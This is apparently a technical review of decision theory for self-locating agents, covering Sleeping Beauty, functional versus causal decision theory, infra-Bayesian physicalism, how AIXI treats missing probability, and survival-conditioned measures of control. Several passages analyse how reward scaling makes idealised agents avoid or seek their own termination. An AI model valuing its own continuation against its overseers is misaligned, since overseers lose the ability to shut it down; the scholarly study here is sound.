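*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) considers agents who don't know which of several copies they are. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday. If the coin landed tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she cannot tell which day it is. "Halfers" say she should then give heads a probability of one half, because she always knew she would wake up and has learned nothing new. "Thirders" say the answer is one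 third, because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads.

Armstrong sets this question aside and asks what Beauty should do. Suppose that each time she wakes, someone offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. On Sunday, she can work out the highest price x at which she would want her later selves to buy. If she adds up their profits, the expected total is

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2,

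so they should buy at any price below £2/3. If she averages the profits over awakenings, the expected value is

½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x = ½ − x,

so they should buy below £1/2. She behaves like a thirder in one case and a halfer in the other, although both calculations use only the coin's ordinary probability of one half. The difference comes from how much she values her other selves.

Defining a measure of control requires a similar choice between crediting the policy once and crediting each awakening separately. Suppose Beauty pulls one of four levers at each awakening, each pull lights a lamp, and her policy picks the same lever every time. Waking her twice lights two lamps instead of one, but the second lamp adds no information about the policy, so the policy still has 2 bits of control. A measure based on reward could count the second lamp in full.

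Beauty can make her plan on Sunday because she exists then. In another version of the problem, a machine creates one or two Beauties, depending on the coin, and there is no earlier self to make a plan. Armstrong argues that how a problem came about should not affect the decision if the choices, probabilities and consequences are the same, so the created Beauties should act as if they had once had an earlier self. The builder's robot has no earlier self either, so it needs a principle like this to follow the policy it would have chosen in advance. Someone who thinks that an agent's existence changes which options are open to it can reject the principle.

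To cover agents who are not identical, Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the joint decisions two agents could reach. A linking is self-confirming if believing it makes it true. If two identical agents believe they will choose alike, they reason from that belief and do choose alike. If they believe they will choose differently, they still reason the same way and choose alike, so the belief is false. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any other agent that would do the same. It then maximises expected utility given the linking, using the probabilities an outsider would assign to each possible world.

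Agents' decisions can be linked on some questions but not others. In one of Armstrong's examples, each Beauty has an independent one-half chance of valuing the coupon at 5 pence more than its face value. They can rely on making the same decision when the price is below £2/3 or more than 5 pence above £2/3. At prices in between, assuming they will agree would lead them to decide differently.

Armstrong describes anthropic decision theory as the anthropic version of the more general updateless and functional theories. That generality matters in the builder example because Armstrong's linkings connect agents who would each honour the arrangement, and a prediction is not an agent. In functional decision theory, according to *Defending Functional Decision Theory*, the two physical systems need only compute the same function, and neither has to be an agent.

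### The running copy's reply

Schwarz gives the causal decision theorist's reply using a case of blackmail. Someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. Under functional decision theory, the victim should refuse, because blackmailers who are good at predicting people seldom target those who would refuse. Schwarz objects that the victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be. A running robot can likewise reason that the builder has already started it and that lever 2 is worth more.

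Defenders of functional decision theory question the word "already". The LessWrong user dxu argues that the person considering the threat might be real or only a hypothetical in the blackmailer's prediction, and that the decision determines which. Schwarz answers that real people can be sure they are real, and that nothing they do could make them hypothetical.

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz separates deciding from binding oneself in advance. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts $1 million in an opaque box only if it expects the player to take that box alone and leave a second box containing $1,000. Schwarz accepts that people who know about the game before the prediction should commit themselves to taking one box if they can. But in Schwarz's view, when they later take the box, they are carrying out a plan, not making a decision. On this view,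 the 0.53 bits in the builder example belong to whoever or whatever fixed the program, such as the programmer.

The blog post *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* concedes that the kind of person who takes one box does better on average, but holds that decision theory is about which act is rational, not what kind of agent to be.

Schwarz also doubts that being the right kind of agent always leads to better outcomes. In a variation called Newcomb's Revenge, the predictor fills the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the variation, but those who would take only one in the original leave with $1,000, while the others leave with $1,001,000.

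This is a strong objection to the claim that functional decision theory always wins, but it does not change the amount of control. If a second builder started only programs it expected to pull lever 2, the policy would still have 0.53 bits of control over the robot's existence, because capacity measures how much the robot's existence depends on the policy, not whether the robot benefits. A causal decision theorist can accept the figure as a fact about programs and still deny that it gives a running robot any reason to pull lever 1.

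### Recovering the best policy from inside

Causal decision theory can also recommend lever 1 if the robot is unsure where it is. The builder might make the prediction by running a simulation, and the simulated program might be unable to tell that it isn't controlling the robot. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies when such beliefs lead a causal decision theorist to the policy that is best in advance. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that gives equal probability to being real and being in the predictor's simulation should take one box. This is worth $499,500 more on average than taking both, because in the simulation the agent's choice causes the predictor to fill the box.

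The same method works for the builder. Suppose the builder runs a simulation 80 per cent of the time and tosses a coin otherwise, which makes the prediction right 90 per cent of the time. If the program pulls lever 1, there are on average 0.8 simulated runs and 0.9 real ones. A robot that gives each run equal weight, as a thirder would, has a probability of 8/17 of being in a simulation. There, pulling lever 1 causes a start worth 2 points. In a real run, pulling lever 1 costs 1 point. The expected advantage of lever 1 is

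8/17 × 2 − 9/17 × 1 = 7/17,

or about 0.41 points.

Cooper and colleagues prove, without assuming actual simulations, that there are beliefs about one's location under which causal decision theory permits the policy that is best in advance. The proof requires the prediction to be a differentiable function of the agent's probabilities of choosing each action.

It may permit other policies too. In one of their examples, jailers wake a prisoner's twin twice, and the second time she does not remember the first. The prisoner benefits only if her twin cooperates both times. For one pattern of dependence between the twins, three policies pass the test: never cooperating, cooperating about 36 per cent of the time, and cooperating about 88 per cent of the time. Cooperating about 88 per cent of the time is the best policy available, and cooperating about 36 per cent of the time is the worst.

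The method can fail if the dependence has jumps, for example if a builder starts only programs whose chance of pulling lever 1 reaches an exact threshold. Cooper and colleagues construct a problem in which no reasonable beliefs about location make the best policy acceptable to a causal decision theorist. They count beliefs as reasonable only if those beliefs give some weight to being every exact copy that might exist and none to being in a situation that cannot occur.

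A simulated run influences whether the builder starts the robot, and a real run influences the lamps, but no run influences both. So the running copy has no control over its own creation. It acts as if it had some only because it is unsure that it is the running copy. A robot that could see that it was real would lose this reason, unless it also identified with things that merely behave as it does. Cooper and colleagues allow this kind of identification because, without it, twins with differently coloured shoes could not treat their choices as connected.

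### Schwarz's procreation case

In Schwarz's best-known counterexample to functional decision theory, someone is deciding whether to have children. Having them would certainly make this person miserable, but a miserable life would still be better than not existing. The person has reason to believe that their father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the father would probably have had none, and this person would not exist. Functional decision theory therefore recommends having children and being miserable, while a causal decision theorist in the same position stays childless and happy.

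*Defending Functional Decision Theory* values a childless life at $1 million and a life with children at $100,000, and assumes that the father's choice matches the child's 99 per cent of the time. A follower of functional decision theory then values having children at $99,000 and not having them at $10,000. A causal decision theorist treats the father's choice as settled and compares $100,000 with $1 million.

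The post argues that these are two different problems, because only followers of functional decision theory had a father who shared their theory. In a fairer version, the father followed whatever procedure his child follows. Causal decision theorists would then choose not to have children, so they would almost certainly never exist. When a commenter objected that the person deciding already exists, the author replied that the decision procedure runs once in the father, and runs again in the child only if the first run's answer is to have children. The father has the same role as the builder in the earlier example.

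Critics can accept all of this and still reject the conclusion. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* replies that the world may be rigged so that rational people get worse outcomes.

Other answers question whether the case makes sense. One commenter on Schwarz's post asks why the father had children, since doing so made him miserable too. If he did it because his own existence depended on his father's choice, the same question arises about the grandfather, and so on back to someone who had no such reason. Another commenter concludes that the father's choice must have been different from his child's. Schwarz points out that the case requires only reason to believe, not certainty, that the father faced the same choice. The regress therefore justifies asking for more detail, but it does not show that the case is impossible. It also does not arise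 for the builder, who need not follow the program's policy.

The procreation case shows that anyone who credits control to a rule must decide how far the rule extends. The builder examines one particular program, whereas the father only followed the same general theory. Schwarz objects that functional decision theory considers what would happen if the whole theory gave a different recommendation, not just if this one person were disposed to act differently.

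That supposition is also hard to define. A mathematical function's outputs are fixed, so supposing a different output means supposing something impossible, and in ordinary mathematics anything follows from an impossibility. Schwarz asks why the theory does not instead suppose that the agent is of a kind that makes the other choice, which is at least possible. Calculating the 0.53 bits requires only this second kind of supposition, because it compares what the builder does with two different programs. Measuring control over a twin or a father also requires specifying which other minds would change along with the program.

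### Treating existence as a hypothesis

Most models of an agent divide the world into the agent and an environment that exchange actions and observations, so the agent exists under every hypothesis. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel) removes this division. Its hypotheses are joint beliefs about the physical world and the outputs of computations, including that of the agent's own program.

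A mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines which computations the universe runs under such a hypothesis. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a later post, gives the example of 7 × 9. The universe has run this calculation if the physical facts are compatible with only one answer, for instance because a calculator computed it or 63 objects were arranged in a grid. It has not run the calculation if the physical facts would be the same whether the answer were 63 or 42. An agent built this way does not assume that it exists. Its program has more influence under hypotheses in which the universe is more likely to run it, so the agent chooses its actions mainly with those hypotheses in mind.

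For a program with two possible outputs, Kosoy and Appel derive a simple formula for the highest probability the hypothesis allows of the program not running at all. It equals the amount of probability shared by the distributions of physical outcomes under each output. In the builder example, the two policies overlap only in the "never started" column, where they share 10 per cent. The chance that the program runs nowhere is therefore at most 10 per cent, even for a program that pulls lever 2 and has a 90 per cent chance of never controlling the robot. This agrees with the simulation story, in which the builder simulates the program 80 per cent of the time and otherwise tosses a coin. The program goes entirely unrun only if the builder tosses the coin and it comes up against starting the robot, which happens 10 per cent of the time.

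The program can therefore run without anyone starting the robot, and its output then affects whether anyone does. But Kosoy and Appel do not credit the policy with every such effect. Updateless decision theory would count whatever the program outputs anywhere, including in copies with false memories. Kosoy and Appel consider this unfair to the agent, because it must trust its memory to learn from experience. Under their definition, a policy is responsible only for its response to histories whose earlier steps the program really went through.

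According to the later post, the framework's biggest gap is that it has no theory of how such agents would learn. The original version required that an agent never prefer the universe to run fewer computations. For a selfish agent, this made death the worst possible outcome and meant that an extra copy could never be a loss. The later post removes the requirement, so the designer has to specify how good or bad it is for the agent's program not to run.

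## Does missing probability mean death or ignorance?

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, does not explicitly assign a value to no longer running, but its mathematics may imply one. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward across them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that, by definition, no agent can score higher than AIXI on a measure of intelligence that averages reward over the same environments, and that neither AIXI nor the measure is computable. Researchers use AIXI as an idealised model of an intelligent agent, not as a design for building one.

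AIXI's probabilities for the next observation add up to less than one. Each of its hypotheses is a program that prints observations in response to the agent's actions, and some of these programs eventually halt or loop forever without printing anything more. Suppose three programs have equal weight. One predicts a red light, another predicts a green light and the third prints nothing. Red and green then each have a probability of one third, and the remaining third belongs to no observation, which *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes as probability that "gets lost".

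AIXI cannot leave out the faulty programs, because no algorithm can identify all of them. Sterkenburg explains why theorists accept them, using an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable prediction method, there is a computable sequence in which the method gave each term a probability of at most 50 per cent. No computable method can therefore learn every computable pattern. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which AIXI extends to agents that act, avoids this limit by admitting programs that may stop.

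The missing amount is the semimeasure loss:

L(h, a) = 1 − Σ P(e | h, a).

Here h is the history so far, a is the agent's next action, and the sum covers every possible next observation e. Campbell, in *The Semimeasure Property of Algorithmic Probability*, asks whether the shortfall is a feature of the theory or a bug. Suppose a model gives red a probability of 50 per cent and green 30 per cent. There are at least three ways to read the missing 20 per cent:

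- **Death.** There is a 20 per cent chance that the agent will never observe anything again.
- **Ignorance.** A light will come on, but the model does not fully specify which. Red has a probability somewhere between 50 and 70 per cent, and green has the rest.
- **Rescaling.** The model's probabilities have the right proportions but the wrong total, so red has 62.5 per cent and green 37.5 per cent.

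The death reading counts stopping as an outcome, as an unconditional measure of control does. Rescaling leaves it out, as a survival-conditioned measure does.

### Death as zero reward

Martin and colleagues defend the death reading. They point out that it is general, because for any sequence of death risks there is a semimeasure that represents it. They also prove that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, the missing probability has the same effect as an absorbing state with a reward of zero.

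The proof takes an environment with missing probability and adds a new observation, "dead". This observation receives the missing probability and a reward of zero, and it repeats forever once it occurs. The probabilities now add up to one, and every history in which the agent is alive keeps its probability and rewards. The dead steps add no reward, so every policy has the same expected reward in both environments and the agent acts the same way. The agent therefore treats death as worth zero, even though nobody specified that value, and it needs no explicit concept of death to do so.

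*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a small example called the perilous environment. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the run. Rewards count for ½ at the first step, ¼ at the second, ⅛ at the third and so on.

An agent that always takes action 1 earns ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, which adds up to 1. An agent that always takes action 2 has to survive each step to collect its reward, so the expected total is

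2 × (½ × ½ + ¼ × ¼ + ⅛ × ⅛ + …) = 2 × ⅓ = ⅔.

If missing probability means death, action 1 is better. The timing of the reward matters. If action 2 gave its 2 points just before the run ended, the agent would always collect the first reward, and action 2's total would double to 4/3.

The result also depends on how the agent adds up rewards. According to *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), the original definition of AIXI for an unlimited future counts only the rewards in histories that never end. Always taking action 2 then has zero value, because such a run is certain to end eventually. In Leike and Hutter's example, one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the world, while another gives a tiny reward and lets the world continue without any more rewards. An agent using the original definition chooses the tiny reward. Unlike conditioning on survival, this definition discards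 the histories that end but doesn't raise the probabilities of the others. Leike and Hutter recommend counting every reward the agent receives, mainly because this makes a near-optimal agent easier to approximate. Martin and colleagues also count rewards this way.

### Moving the rewards

Adding the same amount to every reward normally doesn't change what an agent should do, because it raises the value of every policy equally. This is no longer true if some histories end, since the agent receives the extra amount only while it is alive and death remains worth zero.

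Martin and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death, provided that some other action offers a positive value. If all rewards are negative, as they can be on a scale from −1 to 0, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available. For example, one engineer might score a warehouse robot each hour from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect), while another scores it from −1 (useless) to 0 (perfect). The two scales contain the same information, but such an agent would protect itself under the first and destroy itself under the second.

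The agent's attitude to risk changes before the rewards become negative. If we subtract ½ from both rewards in the perilous environment, action 1 gives a reward of ½ and action 2 gives 1½. Both policies then have a value of exactly ½. If we subtract any more, action 2 becomes the better choice, even if both rewards are still positive. An engineer could therefore make the agent accept a one-half chance of death at every step by shifting the reward scale in an apparently harmless way.

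A designer can prevent this by adding an explicit death state and shifting its reward along with the others, much as POWER draws the off state's reward in the same way as every other state's. Martin and colleagues also suggest using the effect. An agent with negative rewards might destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They call the proposal tentative and acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be a significant challenge.

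### Confidence that grows with survival

AIXI has to infer which environment it is in from what it observes. If missing probability means death, it can never learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues show that, as a result, AIXI assigns a higher probability to there being no danger each time it survives danger.

Suppose the agent is unsure whether it is in the perilous environment or a safe twin, in which action 2 gives a reward of 2 and never ends the run. Rescaling the perilous environment produces this twin. Surviving action 2 is certain in the safe twin but has only a one-half chance in the perilous environment, so each time the agent takes action 2 and survives, the odds in favour of peril halve. If they start at 1,000 to 1, they are about even after ten survivals and about 1,000 to 1 in favour of safety after twenty.

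If the environment really is perilous, only about one agent in a million survives twenty times. The survivors have applied the rules of probability correctly, and they would usually be right if their starting odds reflected how common perilous environments are. They are wrong here because the example stipulates that the danger is real. Martin and colleagues prove more generally that, whatever the true risk, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying tends towards zero along the path it actually follows. The theorem does not imply that many agents get far along that path.

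This affects any measure of control that an agent calculates from its own beliefs. Suppose the lever machine runs for many rounds, with a 50% chance of a power cut before each, and the robot begins with the same 1,000 to 1 odds in favour of danger. At first it estimates its unconditional empowerment for the next round at about 1 bit, which is correct. After surviving ten rounds it estimates about 1.5 bits, and after twenty almost 2. Its unconditional estimate has risen almost to the survival-conditioned value, although the machine has not changed.

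The agent's confidence does not extend to actions it has never tried. Martin and colleagues write that AIXI "learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". In another of their examples, one action is always safe and the other amounts to jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so its observations fit a deadly cliff and a harmless one equally well, and it never gets a reason to change its beliefs about the cliff.

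The same thing can happen in the perilous environment. An agent prefers action 2 to action 1 only if it puts the odds of peril below 3 to 1. If it starts at 1,000 to 1, it takes action 1, which has the same result in both environments, so the odds never change. But suppose a fault makes it take action 2 nine times and it happens to survive them all. The odds are then about 2 to 1, so the agent will keep choosing action 2 even without a fault.

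### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability, called semimeasure loss, has anything to do with the agent's death. A program that stops printing could mean that the world has ended, or only that this program has nothing more to predict. They say they know of no strong arguments that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a chance of death. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a short post about the paper, Wyeth says the death interpretation has not been sufficiently justified.

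An alternative treats the agent's beliefs as a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions. The set contains every distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the model does. If probability goes missing after some history, the distributions in the set may assign it to any continuation of that history. The model does not imply that one continuation is more likely than another, so the agent is completely ignorant within the limits set by these minimum probabilities.

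An agent that has a set of distributions needs a rule for turning them into a single value. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet. To calculate it for non-negative scores, take each possible level of score, ask how much probability the model guarantees to results at or above that level, and add up the answers. For a fair die, the chances of rolling at least 1, at least 2 and so on up to 6 are

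1 + 5/6 + 4/6 + 3/6 + 2/6 + 1/6 = 3.5,

which is the ordinary average.

Now suppose a model gives one sixth to each face from 1 to 5 and leaves the last sixth unassigned. Every roll is at least 1, so the first term is still 1, but the unassigned sixth does not count towards any higher level. The total is

1 + 4/6 + 3/6 + 2/6 + 1/6 + 0 = 2.67.

This is the average if the missing sixth belongs to face 1, the worst face. Treating the missing sixth as a score of zero gives 2.5, and rescaling gives 3. In general, for the semimeasures that Wyeth and Hutter study, the Choquet integral is the lowest expected value under any distribution in the set, so an agent that maximises it chooses the policy with the best worst case.

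If the possible rewards include 0 and none are negative, the worst continuation of any history is a reward of zero forever. Death has the same value in Martin and colleagues' proof. Wyeth and Hutter therefore recover the standard value function exactly, without assuming that the agent dies. In such cases, we cannot tell from an agent's behaviour whether it treats missing probability as death or as an unknown future about which it assumes the worst.

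The two readings give different values when 0 is not a possible reward. In the perilous environment, the only rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step. Wyeth and Hutter note that the Choquet value of action 2 is then higher than ⅔. An agent that always takes action 2 is guaranteed at least 1 point per step, which is worth 1 in total, and its chance of an extra point at each step adds ⅓. This makes the total 4/3, so action 2 is now better than action 1. Assuming the worst continuation doesn't change this, because no continuation gives less reward than action 1.

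The readings also differ when every reward shifts by the same amount. Subtracting 3 from every reward also lowers the worst possible reward by 3, so every policy's worst-case value falls by 3. If rewards of 0, 1 and 2 become −3, −2 and −1, action 1 is worth −2 and action 2 is worth −7/3, so the agent still prefers action 1. An agent that assumed death was worth zero would switch to action 2, which it would value at −1/3. The worst-case rule therefore removes the dependence on the reward scale that Martin and colleagues found, but the designer has to specify which rewards are possible, including ones the environment never gives.

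Wyeth and Hutter also mention a technical advantage. For suitable non-negative goals, a computer can calculate ever closer underestimates of the worst-case value. This generally fails under the death reading when some rewards are negative. But they acknowledge that the advantage does not directly improve the best existing result on approximating AIXI. They also accept that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism. An agent could just as well consider the best case, in which action 2 is worth 2. If 0 is a possible reward, the value of action 2 can be anywhere from ⅔ to 2, so the choice between the actions depends on the agent's attitude to uncertainty.

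### Rescaling the probabilities

Solomonoff's own remedy was to rescale. At each step, divide the probability of each observation by the total for all observations:

P′(e | h, a) = P(e | h, a) / Σ P(x | h, a), where x runs over every possible next observation.

In the perilous environment, conditioning on receiving another observation in this way turns a one-half chance of surviving action 2 into certainty. Always taking action 2 is then worth 2 × (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 2, and action 1 is still worth 1. The agent prefers action 2 because rescaling leaves out the risk of death, which was the only reason to avoid it.

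| Treatment of missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, worth zero | 1 | ⅔ | Action 1 |
| Ignorance, worst case, if a reward of 0 is possible | 1 | ⅔ | Action 1 |
| Ignorance, worst case, if only 1 and 2 are possible | 1 | 4/3 | Action 2 |
| Rescaling | 1 | 2 | Action 2 |
| Counting only runs that never end | 1 | 0 | Action 1 |

The best evidence for rescaling comes from prediction. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, consider sequences of zeros and ones in which the odd-numbered digits can be anything and each even-numbered digit repeats the one before. They show that Solomonoff's predictor learns to predict the even-numbered digits if its probabilities are rescaled. Without rescaling, its probability for the correct even-numbered digit does not approach 1 on some of these sequences.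 This surprised them, because other results in the field had not depended on rescaling.

Their proof relied on an unpublished result. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) have since proved the positive result for a slightly narrower class of patterns and measured how quickly the rescaled predictor learns. Its errors shrink to zero, but for repeated digits they can shrink so slowly that their sum is infinite. Bauwens and Kuznetsov also suspect that the failure without rescaling affects only some versions of the universal predictor.

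These results support rescaling for prediction, but they all concern sequences that never end. A predictor of such sequences loses nothing by reassigning the probability set aside for an ending. In the perilous environment, however, the sequence can end, and whether it does depends on the agent's actions.

There is also more than one way to rescale. Suppose a model gives red and green lights equal chances of appearing first, and its program stops half the time after green. Rescaling one step at a time leaves a 50 per cent chance that the first light is red. If we condition on seeing two lights, that chance rises to two thirds, because half of the green histories drop out. Lattimore and colleagues consider the stepwise version the most attractive, both philosophically and technically. Leike and Hutter show that it also has a practical advantage, because a computer can approach its predictions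 in the limit, but not those of a version that keeps only programs with endless output.

### When each reading fits

In the perilous environment, missing probability by definition means death, because Wyeth and Hutter specify that the run ends. For a real robot, an outsider could test whether it means death by running a thousand copies. If the model's missing probability is 20 per cent and about 200 copies stop responding, the missing probability is a good estimate of the risk. The robot could not run this test on itself, because it would never observe its own failure.

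For AIXI, the link between missing probability and death is weaker. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) interprets the shortfall as the probability that a machine's output stops at that point, which concerns a program and not the hardware the agent runs on. A program could predict that the agent's sensors will go blank forever after a fire, without any missing probability. Another could stop printing because of a quirk in its code, while the agent is in no danger. Sterkenburg raises the related objection that if the universe might end, its end could be represented as one more symbol in the sequence. Martin and colleagues' "dead" observation does this, and makes the missing probability unnecessary. Sterkenburg considers semimeasures mainly a formal necessity.

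Missing probability is better read as ignorance if the agent often keeps receiving observations after its model stops making predictions. A delivery robot's model might predict nothing beyond the top of a staircase, even though the robot can climb the stairs and keep going. Any practical approximation of AIXI would have such gaps, because some programs would not finish calculating their next prediction in time. Whether the agent should then assume the worst depends on what it could lose, so this cannot be determined from the missing probability alone.

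Rescaling suits questions that are already conditional, such as which lamp will come on if any lamp does. It can also be harmless when every action has the same amount of missing probability. If both actions in the perilous environment ended the run half the time, they would be worth ⅓ and ⅔ under the death reading and 1 and 2 after rescaling. Action 2 would be better either way.

How we interpret missing probability affects measures of control as well as rewards. Suppose a model of the lever machine gives a one-half chance to the lamp that matches the lever and leaves the other half unassigned. The machine scores 1 bit if the missing half means a power cut, and 2 bits if we rescale. If the missing half means ignorance, the lever might always light its own lamp, which gives 2 bits, or it might light one of the other three lamps half the time, which gives as little as 0.21 bits. The worst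 case for ignorance is well below the score for a power cut because an onlooker can tell from a dark row that the lever had no effect, but can be misled by a wrong lamp.

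## Does conditioning on survival create false control?

Rescaling a model's probabilities and scoring only the runs the agent survives both remove the futures in which it dies. An agent that arranged to die whenever it failed would therefore succeed in every run that remained.

Aaronson's *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* applies this idea to logic puzzles. Each puzzle is a formula with true-or-false variables, and the solver has to find a setting of the variables that makes the formula true. Checking a setting is quick, but nobody knows a quick way to find a working one for every formula that has one. The solver picks a setting at random and ceases to exist if the formula comes out false. With 20 variables, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, settings. If only one works, the solver succeeds about once in a million runs, but it has the solution in every run it survives.

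If a formula had no solution, the solver would die every time. Aaronson avoids this by letting the solver do nothing, and survive, with a probability of about one in a trillion for 20 variables. If the formula has a solution, survivors that found it outnumber survivors that did nothing by about a million to one. A survivor that did nothing can therefore be almost certain that the formula has no solution. Aaronson calls this kind of computing, in which the user's existence may depend on the computer's output, anthropic computing.

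### What the discarded runs would be worth

Postselection means discarding every run in which a chosen event does not happen. In *Quantum Computing, Postselection, and Probabilistic Polynomial-Time*, Aaronson shows that a quantum computer with postselection could efficiently solve exactly the problems in the complexity class PP (PostBQP = PP).

PostBQP is the set of yes-or-no problems that a quantum computer could solve efficiently if it could postselect on one of its own measurements. The computer must answer correctly in at least two thirds of the runs it keeps, but those runs can be extremely rare, as long as they are possible. PP is an older class, and one of its hardest problems is deciding whether at least half of all settings of a formula's variables make the formula true.

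This can be much harder than finding a single solution. With 20 variables, it may require distinguishing 524,288 working settings from 524,287, which would take on the order of a trillion tests if settings were chosen at random. Testing every setting once would be quicker, but each extra variable doubles the work.

Aaronson's proof shows how postselection gets around this. Suppose s of the 2ⁿ settings work. By discarding runs, the computer can prepare a quantum state with two parts, one proportional to s and the other to 2ⁿ − 2s. The second part is positive if fewer than half of the settings work, and zero or negative otherwise. A measurement can reliably detect that the second part is positive only if the two parts are similar in size, so the computer tries 2n + 1 weightings, or 41 for 20 variables. If fewer than half of the settings work, at least one weighting makes the parts similar enough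 in size.

The theorem describes the power that conditioning would give if someone could make the discarded runs not count. A solver that kills itself does not achieve this. Over all runs it is still guessing, and anyone who wanted the answer would have to start about a million solvers to get one survivor. Aaronson suggests treating the difficulty of such puzzles as a principle of physics, which would imply that no valid theory can allow arbitrary conditioning on one's own existence. An evaluator who treated the survivors' success rate as an ability would also be ignoring the discarded runs, and would credit a machine that guesses at random with solving any puzzle at the first attempt.

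### Which scores go up

Excluding the cases where the solver stops running inflates some of its scores and lowers others. Suppose the solver can enter any of the 1,048,576 settings, and the outcome is whether it is still running afterwards.

| Score for the 20-variable solver | All runs | Surviving runs only |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving the puzzle | About one in a million | 1 |
| Individual power, with solving the puzzle as the only goal | −20 bits | 0 bits |
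| Empowerment | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The first two scores depend on whether the solver achieves its goal. Individual power, Heitzig and Potham's measure, is here the logarithm of the chance of success, so it rises by about 20 bits when that chance rises from one in a million to certainty.

Empowerment does not rise, because an onlooker who finds the solver dead learns that it typed a wrong setting, just as they would from a screen showing the word "wrong". The solver can produce either of two outcomes, which is worth 1 bit with or without the lethal device. Only one setting remains among survivors, so the conditioned score is zero. That score is still fragile, as it was with the lethal lever. It would jump to 20 bits if every wrong setting left a minute chance of survival and the solver could read what it had typed.

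The survivor's success is partly real. The survivor was lucky to pick its answer, but that answer does make the formula true, so a second solver that copies it for the same puzzle will survive too. The survivor is therefore right to trust its answer, unlike the agent whose lucky escapes convince it that a real danger is absent.

### Survivors who seem to control Death

Copying a survivor's choice does not always improve the chance of surviving. In *A Mechanism for Entanglement?*, Price and Wharton (2024) describe a traveller and Death who each choose between going to Damascus and going to Aleppo. If they choose the same city, they meet and the traveller dies. Suppose each of them decides by tossing a coin. Among survivors, every traveller went to the city that Death did not visit, so the traveller's choice gives a full bit of information about Death's choice, although neither choice influences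 the other. But a new traveller who copies a survivor's choice of Aleppo still has a one-in-two chance of dying.

Statisticians call this collider bias. A collider is a variable with two or more causes, and selecting cases by its value can make independent causes look connected. Here the collider is the traveller's survival. Price and Wharton point out that we can't infer from such connections what would have happened otherwise. If a survivor had gone to the other city, they would have met Death there, even though they might think Death would have changed plans too.

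A broken version of the lever machine, in which the levers are not connected to the lamps, has the same structure. A randomiser lights one of the four lamps, and the robot loses power unless it has pulled the lever with the same number. In every run the robot survives, the lit lamp has the same number as the lever it pulled.

| What the measure records | Score for the broken machine |
|---|---|
| The lamps, in all runs | 0 bits |
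| The robot's own sensor, which goes blank when the robot is off, in all runs | 0.50 bits |
| The lamps and whether the robot is on, in all runs | 0.81 bits |
| The lamps, in surviving runs only | 2.00 bits |

The last score equals the working machine's, so survival-conditioned empowerment does create false control in this case. The two middle scores reflect the robot's real influence over its own survival, because for any given lamp, the robot's choice of lever decides whether the robot stays on. When lamp 3 is lit, for example, an onlooker knows that the robot pulled lever 3 if it is still running and another lever if it is off.

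Two natural precautions do not solve the problem. The first is to choose the lever from outside instead of observing which one the robot pulls. This rules out a common cause of the lever choice and the lamp's state, but the false connection appears later, when someone discards the runs the robot did not survive. The second is to check that the levers are equally safe. Each lever does leave the robot running one time in four, but different levers save it in different runs, which is enough to distort the comparison.

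It also shows a limit of splitting unconditional empowerment into control over survival and control while alive. The robot is equally likely to survive whichever lever it pulls, so its control over survival is zero, and the sensor's whole half bit counts as control while alive. Scoring the lamps alone, over all runs, shows that the robot has no influence over them.

The connection can become real if something forces the outcome. In Price and Wharton's variation, the traveller is fated to meet Death. If the traveller goes to Aleppo, Death goes there too, so the traveller in effect controls where Death goes. Price and Wharton call this a constrained collider, and leave open whether the connection is causal. A programmer could make a version of the broken machine that redraws the lamp until it matches the robot's lever. The lever would then determine the lamp, and 2 bits would be the correct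 score.

Nature may not offer many such constraints. *Taming Entanglement* (2025) argues that quantum physics does, and cites Horowitz and Maldacena's hypothesis that the interior of a black hole must end in one particular state. Aaronson mentions the same hypothesis as an example of physics that would have to be wrong if no physical process can solve hard puzzles easily.

### Lazy Adam and the number of observers

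The travellers and solvers condition on one agent's survival. *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (Bostrom, 2001) discusses people who seem to gain control by conditioning on how many observers exist, none of whom needs to be at risk of dying.

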